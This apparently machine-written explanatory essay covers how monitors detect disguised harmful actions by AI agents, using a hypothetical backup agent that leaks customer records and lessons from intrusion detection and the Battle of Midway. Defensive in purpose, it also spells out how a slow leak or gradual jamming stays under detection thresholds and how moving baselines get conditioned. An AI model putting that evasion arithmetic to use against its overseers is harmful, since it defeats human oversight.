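# Detecting disguised harmful actions by AI agents from their mismatch with normal activity

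## What it means to check an action against normal activity

Checking actions against normal activity is a way to find harm that looks like ordinary work. Intelligence officers, computer-security engineers and industrial plant operators have long had to decide whether an event that looked routine really was. Their methods are now relevant to AI agents, which are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or an email account. A monitor, which may be a person, a program or another AI model, watches what the agent does and raises an alarm when something looks wrong.

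For example, a company might have an AI agent that runs the nightly backup, copying every file that staff changed during the day to an outside storage provider. During the backup hours, the agent might also send out customer records that should never leave the company. The monitor cannot read the contents of the traffic, but it has the volume of data that leaves each night and logs of the files that staff changed, the jobs that ran and the folders that each job opened.

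Over the past year the backup has averaged 40 gigabytes (GB) a night with a standard deviation of 4 GB, so about two nights in three fall between 36 and 44 GB. That history is a *baseline*, a record or statistical description of normal activity against which the monitor compares new activity. Commercial security products work this way. According to its manual entry, Palo Alto Networks' *Large Upload (Generic)* alarm trains for 30 days and then flags unusually large outbound transfers over routes expected to carry little traffic. A baseline can also describe the inside of an AI model. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) records a model's internal activations (the numbers that its network computes) just before each step of successful runs, and scores a new run by how many standard deviations its least normal step lies from the average of those activations.

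A *dynamics model* predicts what an environment will do next, given its present state and the actions taken. A crude model is enough for the backup. It estimates tonight's upload by adding up the sizes of the files that staff changed today and allowing for compression. If the model predicts 31 GB and 32 GB leave, the 1 GB difference is the *residual*. Flowmon, a network-monitoring product, raises alarms on the same principle. According to Progress' manual page *ANOMALY*, the software predicts traffic statistics from recent history, and each alert shows the predicted value beside the current one. Unlike the backup model, Flowmon does not base its prediction on what causes the traffic.

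The *cover story* is the innocent explanation that a disguised action is meant to suggest, in this example that the backup is running. An *incongruity* is a detail that does not fit the cover story, such as the backup job opening the customer database on a day when nobody had changed it. Such a detail may appear in only one line of a log.

Edward Snowden's removal of secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) is a human parallel. Snowden was a systems administrator, and NPR (2013) reported that his duties included moving especially sensitive documents to a more secure location. Colleagues saw him do this and had no reason to object, and his supervisors did not realise that he was also making copies. SBS's *NSA tech guy explains how Snowden did it* quotes the agency's technology chief, who described the job as a "cover for action". A comparison with Snowden's usual transfers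 would probably have revealed little, since transferring documents was his usual work. The copying was incongruous because relocating the documents did not require it.

### Rare events and events that do not fit

Discussions of anomaly detection often conflate whether an event is rare with whether it fits what its stated cause would produce. For the backup, these two questions can have opposite answers.

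Four times a year, the company rehearses a disaster recovery, and the agent copies the whole 600 GB archive to a second site. That is 140 standard deviations above the nightly average, and a 30-day baseline may well contain no such night. The event is extremely rare but harmless. The rehearsal is on the calendar, and 600 GB is the amount a rehearsal should copy.

Suppose 40 GB are sent out on the night of a public holiday, when the offices are closed and the log lists only 3 GB of changed files. A backup of changed files should have sent about 3 GB, so the residual is 37 GB. A routine backup therefore doesn't explain the transfer, even though its size is exactly the nightly average.

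Much of intrusion detection developed around the rarity question. Dorothy Denning's founding 1987 paper assumed that exploiting a computer system involves using it abnormally, so a monitor could find break-ins by looking for abnormal use. In *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm*, Gates and Taylor (2006) objected that researchers had carried this assumption over from single computers to large networks without checking it. They distinguished three terms that the field had used almost as synonyms. Activity is *anomalous* if it departs from what a model of normal behaviour predicts, *rare* if it seldom happens, and *malicious* if the site's policy treats it as such. A military network may treat any peer-to-peer file sharing as malicious, while a university may regard it as normal. None of the three properties implies another. Their essay is deliberately provocative, but the holiday backup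 shows that the point holds even for one machine doing one job.

In 2014, Gorla, Tavecchia and colleagues made an early attempt to automate checking whether a program's behavior fits its stated purpose. *Checking App Behavior Against App Descriptions* grouped more than 22,500 Android apps by the topics of their published descriptions, then looked in each group for apps that used the phone's functions in unusual ways. Sending messages, for example, is common among apps in general but anomalous in an app that describes itself as a weather forecast. The prototype flagged 56% of malware that was new to it, without using patterns from known malware. The method still relied on rarity, but comparing an app with others that describe themselves similarly is much closer to testing a cover story than comparing it with all apps.

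Checking whether an action fits its claimed purpose takes more knowledge and data than measuring its size. A monitor can count the gigabytes an agent transfers without any information about backups. To test a claim that the transfer is a backup, someone has to know what a backup produces, and the monitor needs logs that the agent cannot write to. Where these requirements can be met, the check helps a good deal. The counter-deception doctrine of Barton Whaley, R. V. Jones and Richards Heuer relies on much the same check.

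### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

Probability theory puts both questions on one scale. The *likelihood ratio* of an observation is

likelihood ratio = P(observation if the activity is harmful) ÷ P(observation if the activity is harmless)

A rarity check uses only the bottom of this fraction. The 600 GB rehearsal is unlikely on any given harmless night, but a leaking agent has to run the same rehearsals on the same dates, so the top is just as small. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the rehearsal gives the monitor almost no evidence either way. On the holiday, the bottom of the fraction depends on whether the monitor takes the day's changes into account. A harmless backup is likely to send about 40 GB on an unspecified night, but the chance that it does so after a day with 3 GB of changes is close to zero. The monitor should use the second probability because it has the log.

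A test can also be designed so that the ratio is exactly 1. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which concerns AI agents that employees run on company computers without permission, tests an agent against an ordinary program it calls a behavioural twin. The twin runs the same script through the same command shell, with the same pattern of connections, and differs only in the remote service it connects to. A detector that ignores the identity of that service must flag both or neither, whatever statistical method it uses. In that case, adding the service's address made it possible to distinguish the two.

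Bayes' rule says how far an observation should move a belief. In terms of odds:

odds of harm after the observation = odds of harm before it × likelihood ratio

The odds before the observation come from the *base rate*, the share of harmful actions among all the actions that the monitor watches. People tend to leave this term out. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates the mistake with a disease that one person in 10,000 has and a test that is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99. The odds of illness are 1 to 9,999 before the test, so after a positive result they are 99 to 9,999, or about 1 to 101. A patient who tests positive therefore has roughly a 1% chance of being ill.

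### The base-rate problem

Stefan Axelsson, then a computer scientist at Chalmers University of Technology, applied the same calculation to computer break-ins. In a hypothetical example for AI agents, a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, which is its *false-alarm rate*. Each day it raises 9 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is real.

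To raise as many true alarms as false ones, the monitor must flag only 9 of the 999,990 harmless actions, a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 111,000. Raising the detection rate hardly helps, because catching all ten harmful actions would add only one true alarm to the same 10,000 false ones.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (journal version, 2000) considers a small office network with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70%, about 58% of alarms would be real. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even with perfect detection. Axelsson argued that the acceptable false-alarm rate depends partly on the people who respond to the alarms. He took studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships to suggest that most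 would lose faith in an alarm system by the time half its alarms were false, although nobody had tested this in computer security. The published anomaly detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates far above what this calculation required.

Researchers were slow to recognize this. Gates and Taylor cite a detector with a reported false-alarm rate of 14% at its best setting, and another paper in which the rate was "only" 4.6%. More than two decades after the original argument, Erbacher (2022) judged in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still did not clearly understand what a low false-alarm rate is.

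Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a classifier that checks the actions of the company's coding agent before they run. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had allowed, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. The table applies these rates to the example above. The base rate of 10 in 1,000,000 comes from the example, not from Anthropic.

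| Rates used | Harmful actions caught | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 1% | 9 | 10,000 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Anthropic, real overstepping | 83% | 0.4% | 8.3 | 4,000 | about 1 in 480 |
| Anthropic, synthetic data theft | 94.3% | 0.4% | 9.4 | 4,000 | about 1 in 425 |
| Break-even | 90% | 0.0009% | 9 | 9 | 1 in 2 |

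The 83% comes from only 52 cases, so the second row is a rough estimate. False alarms are also less of a problem here than they were for Axelsson's lone security officer, because after a wrong block the agent only has to retry once and nobody has to read a report. Where a person must investigate every alarm, 4,000 a day is still far too many. By August 2026 Anthropic had made auto mode the default for most of its plans. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software hands approval back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

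The best public evidence suggests that a base rate of 10 in 1,000,000 is not absurdly low. It comes from OpenAI's monitor of its own internal coding agents. In March 2026, IT Brief UK reported that the monitor had covered tens of millions of agent runs in five months, with about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is at most about one run in 10,000. The rate of harmful actions would be lower on these figures, because each run contains many actions and many of the alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. However, the figures leave out whatever the monitor missed, so they cannot settle the true rate.

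Two changes can raise the share of alarms that are real without a better detector. The first is to judge whole sessions instead of single actions. Axelsson listed the choice of unit as an open problem. If the million actions fall into 10,000 sessions and ten of those contain a harmful action, the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate per session give 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones, so one alarm in twelve is real. However, a session offers many more chances for a false alarm than a single action does, so it is harder to hold the rate at 1%. The second change is to combine *channels*, which are separate sources of observations such as a traffic meter and a file log. Likelihood ratios multiply when the observations are independent. One alarm in the worked example has a ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.01 = 90, against starting odds of about 1 to 100,000. Three independent alarms have a ratio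 of 729,000, which turns those odds into about 7 to 1 in favour of harm. But requiring all three cuts the detection rate to 73%, and truly independent channels are rare because one busy afternoon can disturb every log at once.

### Small additions to a noisy total

Suppose the agent adds 1 GB of customer records to each nightly backup, and the monitor has only the backup volumes. The average volume rises from 40 to 41 GB. The extra gigabyte is a quarter of a standard deviation, which is too small to detect on a single night.

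Averaging over many nights helps, because random ups and downs partly cancel. The standard error of an average over *n* nights, which is the typical size of its random error, is 4 ÷ √*n* GB. The extra gigabyte equals three standard errors when

1 = 3 × 4 ÷ √*n*, so √*n* = 12 and *n* = 144.

After 144 nights, when 144 GB are gone, the expected nightly average is three standard errors above normal. Because of chance, the actual average will still be below that level about half the time.

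The same evidence looks weaker when measured by its likelihood ratio. If the monitor tests for exactly the right leak and the volumes follow a bell curve, a single night at 41 GB has a ratio of about 1.03. Over 144 nights that average 41 GB, the ratios multiply to about 90, the same as one alarm in the worked example. If one backup agent in 100,000 were leaking, the odds after those 144 nights would still be more than 1,000 to 1 against a leak. Reaching even odds would take about 370 such nights.

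These calculations assume that the monitor knows the baseline exactly, that the baseline doesn't change, and that each night is independent of the last. For real backups, these assumptions hold only approximately. A baseline estimated from 30 nights has a standard error of about 0.73 GB. Three times that is 2.2 GB, so a 1 GB leak would never reach the threshold of three standard errors, however long the monitor watched afterwards. Growth of 2.5% in the company's files also adds 1 GB a night, and a monitor can't distinguish this from a leak by volume alone. If busy days come in runs, each night adds less new information because it resembles the nights around it. A correlation of 0.5 between one night and the next roughly triples the wait, to about 430 nights. Some monitors update the baseline as they go, which accounts for growth but allows *conditioning*, in which a repeated or slowly increasing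 signal comes to count as normal. Axelsson listed this among the weaknesses of anomaly detection.

Communication theory has a theorem about the same trade-off. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) considers a sender who wants to reach a receiver by radio while a warden listens for transmissions. Random bell-curve noise disturbs both the receiver and the warden, and the sender and receiver share a secret codebook. In what follows, α is the probability that the warden raises a false alarm, and β is the probability that the warden misses a real transmission. A warden who never raises an alarm has α = 0 and β = 1, so a sum near 1 means that listening has barely helped. By the theorem, the sender can keep α + β as close to 1 as desired and still deliver a number of bits that grows in proportion to √*n*, where *n*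 is the number of symbols sent ("channel uses" in the paper). If the number of bits grows faster than that, then as *n* increases, either the warden detects the transmission almost surely or the receiver cannot decode it reliably.

If the signal has power *P* and the warden's noise has power σ², no test can push α + β below about 1 − (*P* ÷ 2σ²) × √(*n* ÷ 2). To keep this bound near 1 as *n* grows, the sender must shrink *P* in proportion to 1 ÷ √*n*. The total signal over *n* symbols can then grow only as *n* ÷ √*n*, or √*n*, which is where the square root comes from. If *P* shrinks more slowly, the warden can eventually detect the signal just by measuring the average power received, because the random error in that average also shrinks as 1 ÷ √*n*. Knowing in advance how often the sender transmits helps the warden but doesn't change the square-root scaling.

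The same arithmetic applies to the backup. Over *n* nights, a total leak of up to 12 × √*n* GB stays within three standard errors, which is 120 GB in 100 nights and 1,200 GB in 10,000. The theorem does not apply unchanged to office traffic, because file volumes have weekly rhythms and trends that the theorem's noise lacks. This limit also gives little protection when the secret is small. A list of passwords takes up a few kilobytes, which is too little to notice in a nightly total measured in gigabytes.

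The monitor can reduce the noise. Suppose a dynamics model predicts each night's upload from the list of changed files, and its residuals have a standard deviation of 1 GB instead of 4 GB. The leak then reaches the same threshold of three standard errors after 9 nights instead of 144. Growth in the company's files no longer matters, because the prediction grows with them. Cumulative-sum tests, which add up residuals from night to night, suit a leak whose starting date is unknown. The monitor needs no averaging to use the log entry from the first night, which shows that a backup job opened the customer database on a day when nobody had changed it.

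## Counter-deception doctrine, applied to the Battle of Midway

An odd log entry helps only if somebody notices it and works out why it is there. Military intelligence staffs have often had similar clues before a surprise attack and explained them away. *Counter-deception* is the attempt to recognise that an opponent is hiding or faking something. It can succeed before anyone knows what the opponent really intends. *Countering Foreign Denial and Deception* (2020), an article in the CIA's journal, describes how the United States' counter-deception capability declined steeply after William Casey left as the agency's director in 1987 and how officials rebuilt it in the mid-1990s.

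Most writing on military deception is about how to do it. In *Midway Revisited*, Stech and Elsässer (2004) combined four earlier theories into a procedure for detecting it. They tested the procedure on the Battle of Midway in June 1942, when American aircraft carriers ambushed and sank four Japanese carriers. Their question was whether the Japanese navy could have foreseen the ambush from information it already had.

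### Four errors and their remedies

Stech and Elsässer start from base rates. People judge frequent events fairly well, but deception is rare, and mental shortcuts that work for common events mislead analysts trying to detect it.

The simplest error is to miss an anomaly or dismiss it as irrelevant. "Anomaly" here means evidence that conflicts with current beliefs, so it is close to an incongruity and need not be statistically rare. R. V. Jones, the physicist who led British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, described a case in *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a 1993 talk at the CIA. Britain's chemical-warfare experts dismissed reports that Germany had a nerve gas, probably because they did not know the materials.

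To counter this error, Stech and Elsässer recommend the congruity theory of the deception historian Barton Whaley and his co-author J. Busby, which guides analysts towards the kinds of data most likely to contain anomalies. In *Toward Practical Cyber Counter Deception*, Porter (2016) quotes Whaley's rule that creating a deception also creates all the clues needed to detect it. Whaley added that every deception has at least two incongruities, one about what the deceiver hides and one about what the deceiver shows instead. In the backup example, the opened customer database is an incongruity about the hidden theft, and a backup too large for the day's changed files is an incongruity about the cover story.

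Porter doubts that the rule carries over to computer networks. An inflatable aircraft costs money and leaves physical traces, but faking digital evidence takes little more than typing, and intruders can alter the logs that investigators rely on. Porter would rather ask how many people an operation must have needed, because that is harder to disguise. For instance, he infers from the pace and careful targeting of the hacking group APT29 that it is much larger than an ordinary criminal gang. Whaley's rule is also hard to test, because historians can only study deceptions that came to light. The rule is a good reason to search for incongruities, but a monitor may not have the data to find them.

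Analysts who do notice an anomaly may blame it on a gap in collection or a fault in processing. Jones's answer was to observe the opponent through as many channels as possible and to make each one more sophisticated. The opponent may then fail to block them all, and a false signal may lack the fine detail of a genuine one. Stech and Elsässer also follow Jones in checking the variance and skew (lopsidedness) of the data as well as the average. Suppose the backups from the previous section average 40 GB over a month, as the baseline predicts, but with a standard deviation of 1 GB instead of 4 GB. Office work is rarely that steady, so somebody may be controlling the volume. Genuine backups might also be skewed, with a few very large backups but no correspondingly small ones, and invented figures might lack that long tail.

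Jones also advised intelligence services to run operational experiments, which force the opponent to reveal more. These are *active probes*, tests that produce different results in genuine and disguised cases.

An analyst may accept that an anomaly is real and still not connect it to deception. The remedy is the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), a method that CIA veteran Richards Heuer developed for intelligence analysts. The analyst uses a matrix to compare every item of evidence with every hypothesis, instead of gathering support for a favourite explanation. Heuer also warned that analysts tend to reject deception because they see no evidence of it. McPherson (2010) reports in *Deception Recognition* that Heuer wanted analysts to keep the possibility open until they had disproved it or had at least searched systematically and found nothing.

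Finally, analysts may suspect a deception without testing that suspicion against all the evidence, or without asking how the deception would serve the opponent's wider strategy. Stech and Elsässer address this problem with a model of fraud detection. In *Detecting Deception* (2001), Johnson, Grazioli and colleagues gave 24 partners in international accounting firms four cases about real companies, without telling them that all four had committed fraud. Many of the partners missed the manipulation, but a few caught it consistently. The researchers attributed this success to rules of thumb for interpreting an inconsistency in light of the deceiver's goals, such as asking what the managers would gain if a figure were false. Because every company was fraudulent, the experiment could not show how often the successful partners would have accused an honest one.

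### The modified procedure, ACH-CD

Stech and Elsässer worried that ACH could make analysts easier to deceive. In their simplified account of it, analysts judge P(H | E), the probability of a hypothesis H given the evidence E. Properly calculated with Bayes' rule, that number would be sound. But analysts usually estimate it directly, and then tend to ignore both the base rate of the hypothesis and how often the same evidence turns up when the hypothesis is false. The modified version, ACH-CD (the letters stand for counter-deception), makes them estimate the parts separately:

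1. List hypotheses that exclude one another, including some in which the opponent is hiding or faking something. Add "other" to make the list complete.
2. List the available evidence, including things that analysts expected to observe and did not.
3. For each item and each hypothesis, estimate P(E | H), the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E | not H), its probability if the hypothesis is false. This is the slowest step, and it depends on the analysts' judgement.
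4. Enter the estimates in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of linked events from which software calculates how probable each hypothesis is.
5. Rank possible observations by the logarithm of P(E | H) ÷ P(E | not H), to find the few on which the conclusion depends.
6. Direct new collection to those observations, and revise the conclusion as they come in.

The fraction in step 5 is the likelihood ratio, and its logarithm is 0 for an observation with no value as evidence. The ranking also shows what a deceiver most needs to hide and what would be most worth faking.

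To show why P(E | not H) matters, Stech and Elsässer imagine an intelligence service that detects krypton gas in a Middle Eastern country. They assume that enriching uranium releases krypton, so the service concludes that the country is enriching uranium for weapons. (In reality, the telltale isotope, krypton-85, comes mainly from reprocessing spent reactor fuel, but this does not affect the logic.) However, engineers also use krypton to test pipelines for leaks. Stech and Elsässer give no figures, so suppose that the prior probability of enrichment is 10%, and that the service would detect krypton with probability 0.9 if the country were enriching uranium. If little else in the country releases krypton, P(E | not H) might be 0.03. The likelihood ratio is then 30, and the probability of enrichment rises to 77%. If pipelines are common, P(E | not H) might be 0.6. The ratio is then 1.5, and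 the probability rises to only 14%.

The country might also release krypton on purpose, to deter its neighbours with a weapons programme that does not exist. This possibility belongs in P(E | not H) too, but an analyst who has not listed it as a hypothesis will probably leave it out. Iraq had used a similar bluff. According to McPherson, Saddam Hussein told his interrogator after the 2003 invasion that most of Iraq's banned weapons were long gone, and that he had kept this secret partly to deter Iran from attacking.

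### A broken sensor or a coordinated scheme

An observation can also mislead when no opponent is trying to deceive the observer. Stech and Elsässer use the term *local* deception or denial for a problem with a single source, such as a broken sensor or an informant who invents a report for money. *Global* deception is a coordinated effort by an opponent, who has to hide or fake many events over time and across several channels.

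With one observation, accident and deception can be impossible to tell apart. An aerial photograph with a ship missing looks the same whether fog hid the ship or the enemy laid smoke. Across many observations the two should differ, because unrelated faults rarely form a consistent pattern. If three channels each fail on one day in ten, for unrelated reasons, all three will fail together on about one day in 1,000. An opponent who has to blind all three will do so on every day that matters, so a joint failure on such a day has a likelihood ratio of up to 1,000 in favor of deception. But if a storm also knocks out all three channels on one day in 50, the ratio falls to a little under 50. Calculating the ratio therefore requires a record of how often the channels fail together by accident, and Stech and Elsässer rely on the analysts' experience for this.

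### What the Japanese navy knew

In the spring of 1942 the Japanese navy planned to invade Midway, a small American-held atoll, and to destroy the US Pacific Fleet when it came to defend the island. American codebreakers and intelligence analysts reconstructed more than 90% of the plan. The fleet prepared an ambush near Midway while false radio traffic made its carriers appear to still be in the southwest Pacific.

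Stech and Elsässer take three hypotheses from the Japanese navy's planning. In "late response", the invasion surprises the Americans, who then send their carriers to retake Midway. In "no response", it surprises them, but they don't try to retake the island. In "ambush", they know about the invasion and their carriers are already waiting. The official plan assumed a late response. During war games in early May, participants raised the possibility of American carriers appearing on the Japanese flank, but the umpire's handling of it prevented effective planning for that case. The navy discussed the hypotheses one at a time and never weighed all of them against all the evidence.

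Some of that evidence favoured the official plan. The Japanese believed they had sunk two American carriers, *Lexington* and *Yorktown*, in the Coral Sea in early May, but *Yorktown* survived and fought at Midway. In mid-May their aircraft spotted *Hornet* and *Enterprise* near the Solomon Islands, and until 3 June radio intercepts indicated that both ships were still in the South Pacific.

Other evidence pointed to an ambush. In March, American carrier aircraft had surprised Japanese landing forces off New Guinea. In May, the Americans shot down every long-range Japanese reconnaissance flight sent to Midway. They also occupied French Frigate Shoals, a reef where Japanese submarines were supposed to refuel seaplanes flying to scout Pearl Harbor. At the end of May, Midway's patrols extended their range from 500 to 700 miles, and the share of urgent messages in American radio traffic around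 Hawaii rose sharply.

Individually, most of these events had an innocent or local explanation. Comparing channels would have revealed more. Radio intercepts placed the carriers in the South Pacific, but Japanese forces had not sighted them there since mid-May, and the ships had no apparent objective in the area. Whaley's rule predicts both incongruities, ships missing from view and radio traffic without ships. A missing sighting is negative evidence, which people find hard to use. *Detecting Deception Within a Probabilistic Modelling Framework* (McNaught, 2011) showed that including such evidence improves the performance of belief networks. How much the missing sightings should count depends on how thoroughly the Japanese were searching the area.

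Counting the evidence does not settle which hypothesis is right. In the ACH-CD matrix, Stech and Elsässer mark 8 items for a late response and 9 against, 9 for no response and 8 against, and 9 for an ambush and 7 against. One of the nine items for an ambush is the sighting of American carriers on the morning of 4 June, when the battle had already begun. Without it, the count is 8 to 7 for an ambush and 9 to 7 for no response. They also mark the South Pacific radio traffic as evidence against an ambush. A fleet planning an ambush had good reason to fake such traffic, so by ACH-CD's own logic this item should have counted for little.

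The belief network gives a much clearer result. Stech and Elsässer set starting probabilities that favour the Japanese plan, then add the evidence in date order.

| Hypothesis | Start | April | May | 3 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late response | 70% | 69% | 29% | under 2% |
| No response | 20% | 20% | 1% | under 1% |
| Ambush | 9% | 10% | 70% | 98% |
| Other | 1% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |

In a separate run that used only the signs of hiding and faking, the probability of an ambush rose from 9% to over 85%.

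The full evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of about 500 in favour of an ambush. The evidence up to the end of May contributes a factor of about 24, and the first three days of June contribute a further factor of about 21. The Japanese carriers sailed on 27 May, so much of the warning would have come too late to stop the operation, but in time for a wider search. On 2 June the naval staff concluded that the Americans had discovered the plan and might be sending carriers to ambush the Japanese force. The force never received the staff's urgent message, and the next day it estimated that no American carriers were nearby.

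### The message about Midway's water

The Americans, meanwhile, ran an experiment of the kind that Jones recommended. They knew from intercepted messages that the Japanese code name for the main target was AF, and American intelligence suspected that AF was Midway. The garrison there therefore sent Hawaii an unencrypted message saying that the island was short of water. Japanese listeners intercepted the message and reported to Tokyo that AF was short of water.

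The test was powerful because the Japanese were quite likely to report a water shortage at AF if AF was Midway, but had almost no reason to if it was somewhere else. Silence would have been much weaker evidence that AF was not Midway, because the Japanese might have missed the message or thought it too trivial to report.

The message also gave the Japanese a reason for suspicion, since a garrison expecting trouble would not normally broadcast a weakness in plain language. Stech and Elsässer list it among the signs of American fakery the Japanese could have noticed. They also suggest that the Japanese could have tried a realistic feint in the Coral Sea in late May as a probe. If no American carriers had responded, the radio traffic would have looked doubtful. But a feint would have required ships and fuel, and the carriers might have stayed away for other reasons, so the result would have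 been harder to interpret than the report about AF.

### Hindsight and controlled experiments

Stech and Elsässer knew how the battle ended when they chose the evidence and the probabilities. They describe the probabilities as representative of what a counter-deception analyst would expect, and the result is sensitive to them. Their matrix has 17 items from before the day of the battle. If these were independent, an average likelihood ratio of about 1.44 per item would produce the combined ratio of 500. An analyst who put the average at 1.2 would have given an ambush a probability of 69% instead of 98%. The actual network links events to one another, so it doesn't just multiply 17 ratios, but modest differences in judgement add up similarly. Some items clearly overlap. The American carrier raids early in the year and a British surprise in the Indian Ocean in April are both evidence of the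 same weakness in Japanese reconnaissance.

Midway also provides no false-alarm rate. Estimating one would require applying ACH-CD to operations in which the enemy really was where it seemed to be. Suspicion of deception can be wrong. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff thought that Britain's evidence for the V-1 flying bomb might be a German hoax, meant to distract the Allies from preparing the Normandy landings. They sent the Princeton mathematician H. P. Robertson to examine the work behind it. According to Jones, Robertson was convinced within an hour that the evidence was genuine, and the bombs began to fall on London the following June.

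*Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) reports a later controlled experiment on ordinary ACH, which compared intelligence analysts who had just trained in the method with untrained analysts from the same cohort. The analysts estimated the probability that a person belonged to each of four fictional tribes of unequal size. The ACH group's estimates were slightly less accurate than the control group's. They were also less coherent, meaning that they more often broke rules of probability, such as the rule that the chances of all the alternatives must add up to 100%.

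The analysts' written notes suggest some reasons. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the notes of the 50 participants, who were randomly assigned to use ACH or not. Those trained in ACH did not follow all of its steps, and they were less likely than the others to use the base rates. Dhami and colleagues point out that ACH departs from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses are initially much more probable than others, as they were in this task. This supports Stech and Elsässer's criticism of ACH, but it is not evidence that their modified version works better.

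In *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (2020), Karvetski and Mandel tested ACH with more realistic evidence, giving 227 participants six cases in which the sources varied in reliability and the information in credibility. The ACH group's judgments were again no more coherent than those of people using no technique. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (2024), Dhami, Belton and colleagues questioned whether analysts need a remedy for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In a study of 161 people, a matrix in the usual ACH layout did not reduce the bias. In a second study, most of the 62 Dutch military analysts did not show it.

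A statistical correction worked far better in the 2018 experiment. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's estimates to obey the rules of probability, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%. This partly supports leaving the calculation to software, as ACH-CD does. The result does not address the harder problem of estimating P(E | not H) when an opponent may be faking the evidence, because nobody faked evidence in the tribe task.

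## The Channel Dash of 1942: radar jamming taken for atmospheric interference

On the night of 11 February 1942, the German battlecruisers *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* and the heavy cruiser *Prinz Eugen* left Brest, on the Atlantic coast of France, and headed for Germany through the English Channel. German stations jammed the British coastal radar by transmitting radio noise to drown out the echoes from the ships. British radar operators saw the jamming on their screens but took it for ordinary interference. The British did not raise the alarm until nearly 11:30 the next morning, when the ships had been at sea for more than twelve hours and were approaching the Strait of Dover.

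### A search that had barely taken place

The Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy, had predicted the voyage. *Coastal Warfare*, a chapter of Britain's official naval history, describes a forecast of 2 February that gave the Channel as the most probable route and included "twenty fighters constantly overhead". The German plan called for sixteen. But Bertram Ramsay, the admiral at Dover, expected the ships to reach the strait at or before daylight. Instead, they left Brest in darkness to avoid being seen and passed Dover around midday under fighter cover.

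Three night patrols by radar-equipped aircraft should have detected the ships. On the first patrol line, a fault left the approaches to Brest unwatched for part of the evening. On the second, the aircraft's radar failed and nobody sent a replacement. The aircraft on the third never came within range of the ships. According to *'Executive Fuller!'*, a study by the Royal Air Force (RAF) officer Byford, nobody told Dover or the other commands how much of the watch had lapsed. Commanders therefore assumed that the ships were still in harbour, and the forces waiting to attack them went back to normal readiness.

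A broken radar shows no ships whether or not any are passing, so the lack of sightings has a likelihood ratio of 1. The commanders treated it as if it came from a working patrol. According to the NSA's *The Channel Dash*, decrypted messages had pointed to the Channel in early February, but the British did not read the German naval messages of 10–12 February until the 15th, too late to correct the commanders' mistake.

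At about 9:20 on the morning of the 12th, jamming began to disturb the coastal radar. It had come and gone for some weeks, so nobody paid it much attention until it became continuous an hour later. In that hour the ships covered 27 nautical miles.

### How a moving baseline absorbs a slow change

Conditioning works on an observer who judges each new reading against recent ones. The US Army's *FM 90-2 Chapter 1*, part of a manual on battlefield deception, says it works because people often miss small changes in an indicator even when the total change is large. An automated monitor that keeps updating its baseline has the same weakness.

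Suppose a radar station measures background noise once a day. The reading normally stays within half a unit of 10, and the station raises an alarm if the reading is more than 3 units above the baseline. A jammer then raises the noise by another half a unit each day for two weeks. One monitor keeps its baseline fixed at 10, while another uses the average of the previous five days. The table leaves out the small random variation.

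| Day | Noise | Excess over fixed baseline of 10 | Average of previous five days | Excess over that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 1.5 | 10.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 11 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 3.5 (alarm) | 12 | 1.5 |
| 14 | 17 | 7 (alarm) | 15.5 | 1.5 |

From day 5, the moving average stays 1.5 units below the noise. Random variation could widen the gap to at most 2.5 units, so the second monitor never raises an alarm, even though the noise has risen by 70%.

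If the noise rises by *r* units a day, an average over the previous *w* days settles at *r* × (*w* + 1) ÷ 2 units below the current reading. A longer window therefore helps against a jammer who raises the noise quickly. A 30-day average would also have raised an alarm on day 7, because most of its data would still have come from before the jamming. But a jammer who adds only 0.19 units a day keeps the gap just under 3 units even with a 30-day average, and raises the noise to 17 in a little over five weeks.

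A jammer cannot gradually raise a fixed baseline in this way, but a fixed baseline goes out of date. If a new transmitter nearby permanently raised the noise to 14, the first monitor would raise an alarm every day and its operators would soon ignore it. A station can keep both baselines and track the difference between them. By day 14 the five-day average is 5.5 units above the old baseline, and someone should have to explain that difference before the station accepts the higher level as normal.

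Conditioning can also be described with likelihood ratios. Suppose that jamming accompanies every passage of warships and used to occur on one ordinary morning in 100. A morning of jamming then has a likelihood ratio of 100 in favour of a passage. If the enemy jams every other morning for a few weeks, the ratio falls to 2 because jamming has become more common on harmless days, even though the signal is as strong as before. However, the build-up is also evidence of a planned passage, since interference is increasing along the coast that the ships would have to pass. In 1942 this evidence would not have been conclusive, because the Germans might have been jamming to protect their ordinary convoys.

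### Conflicting accounts of the jamming

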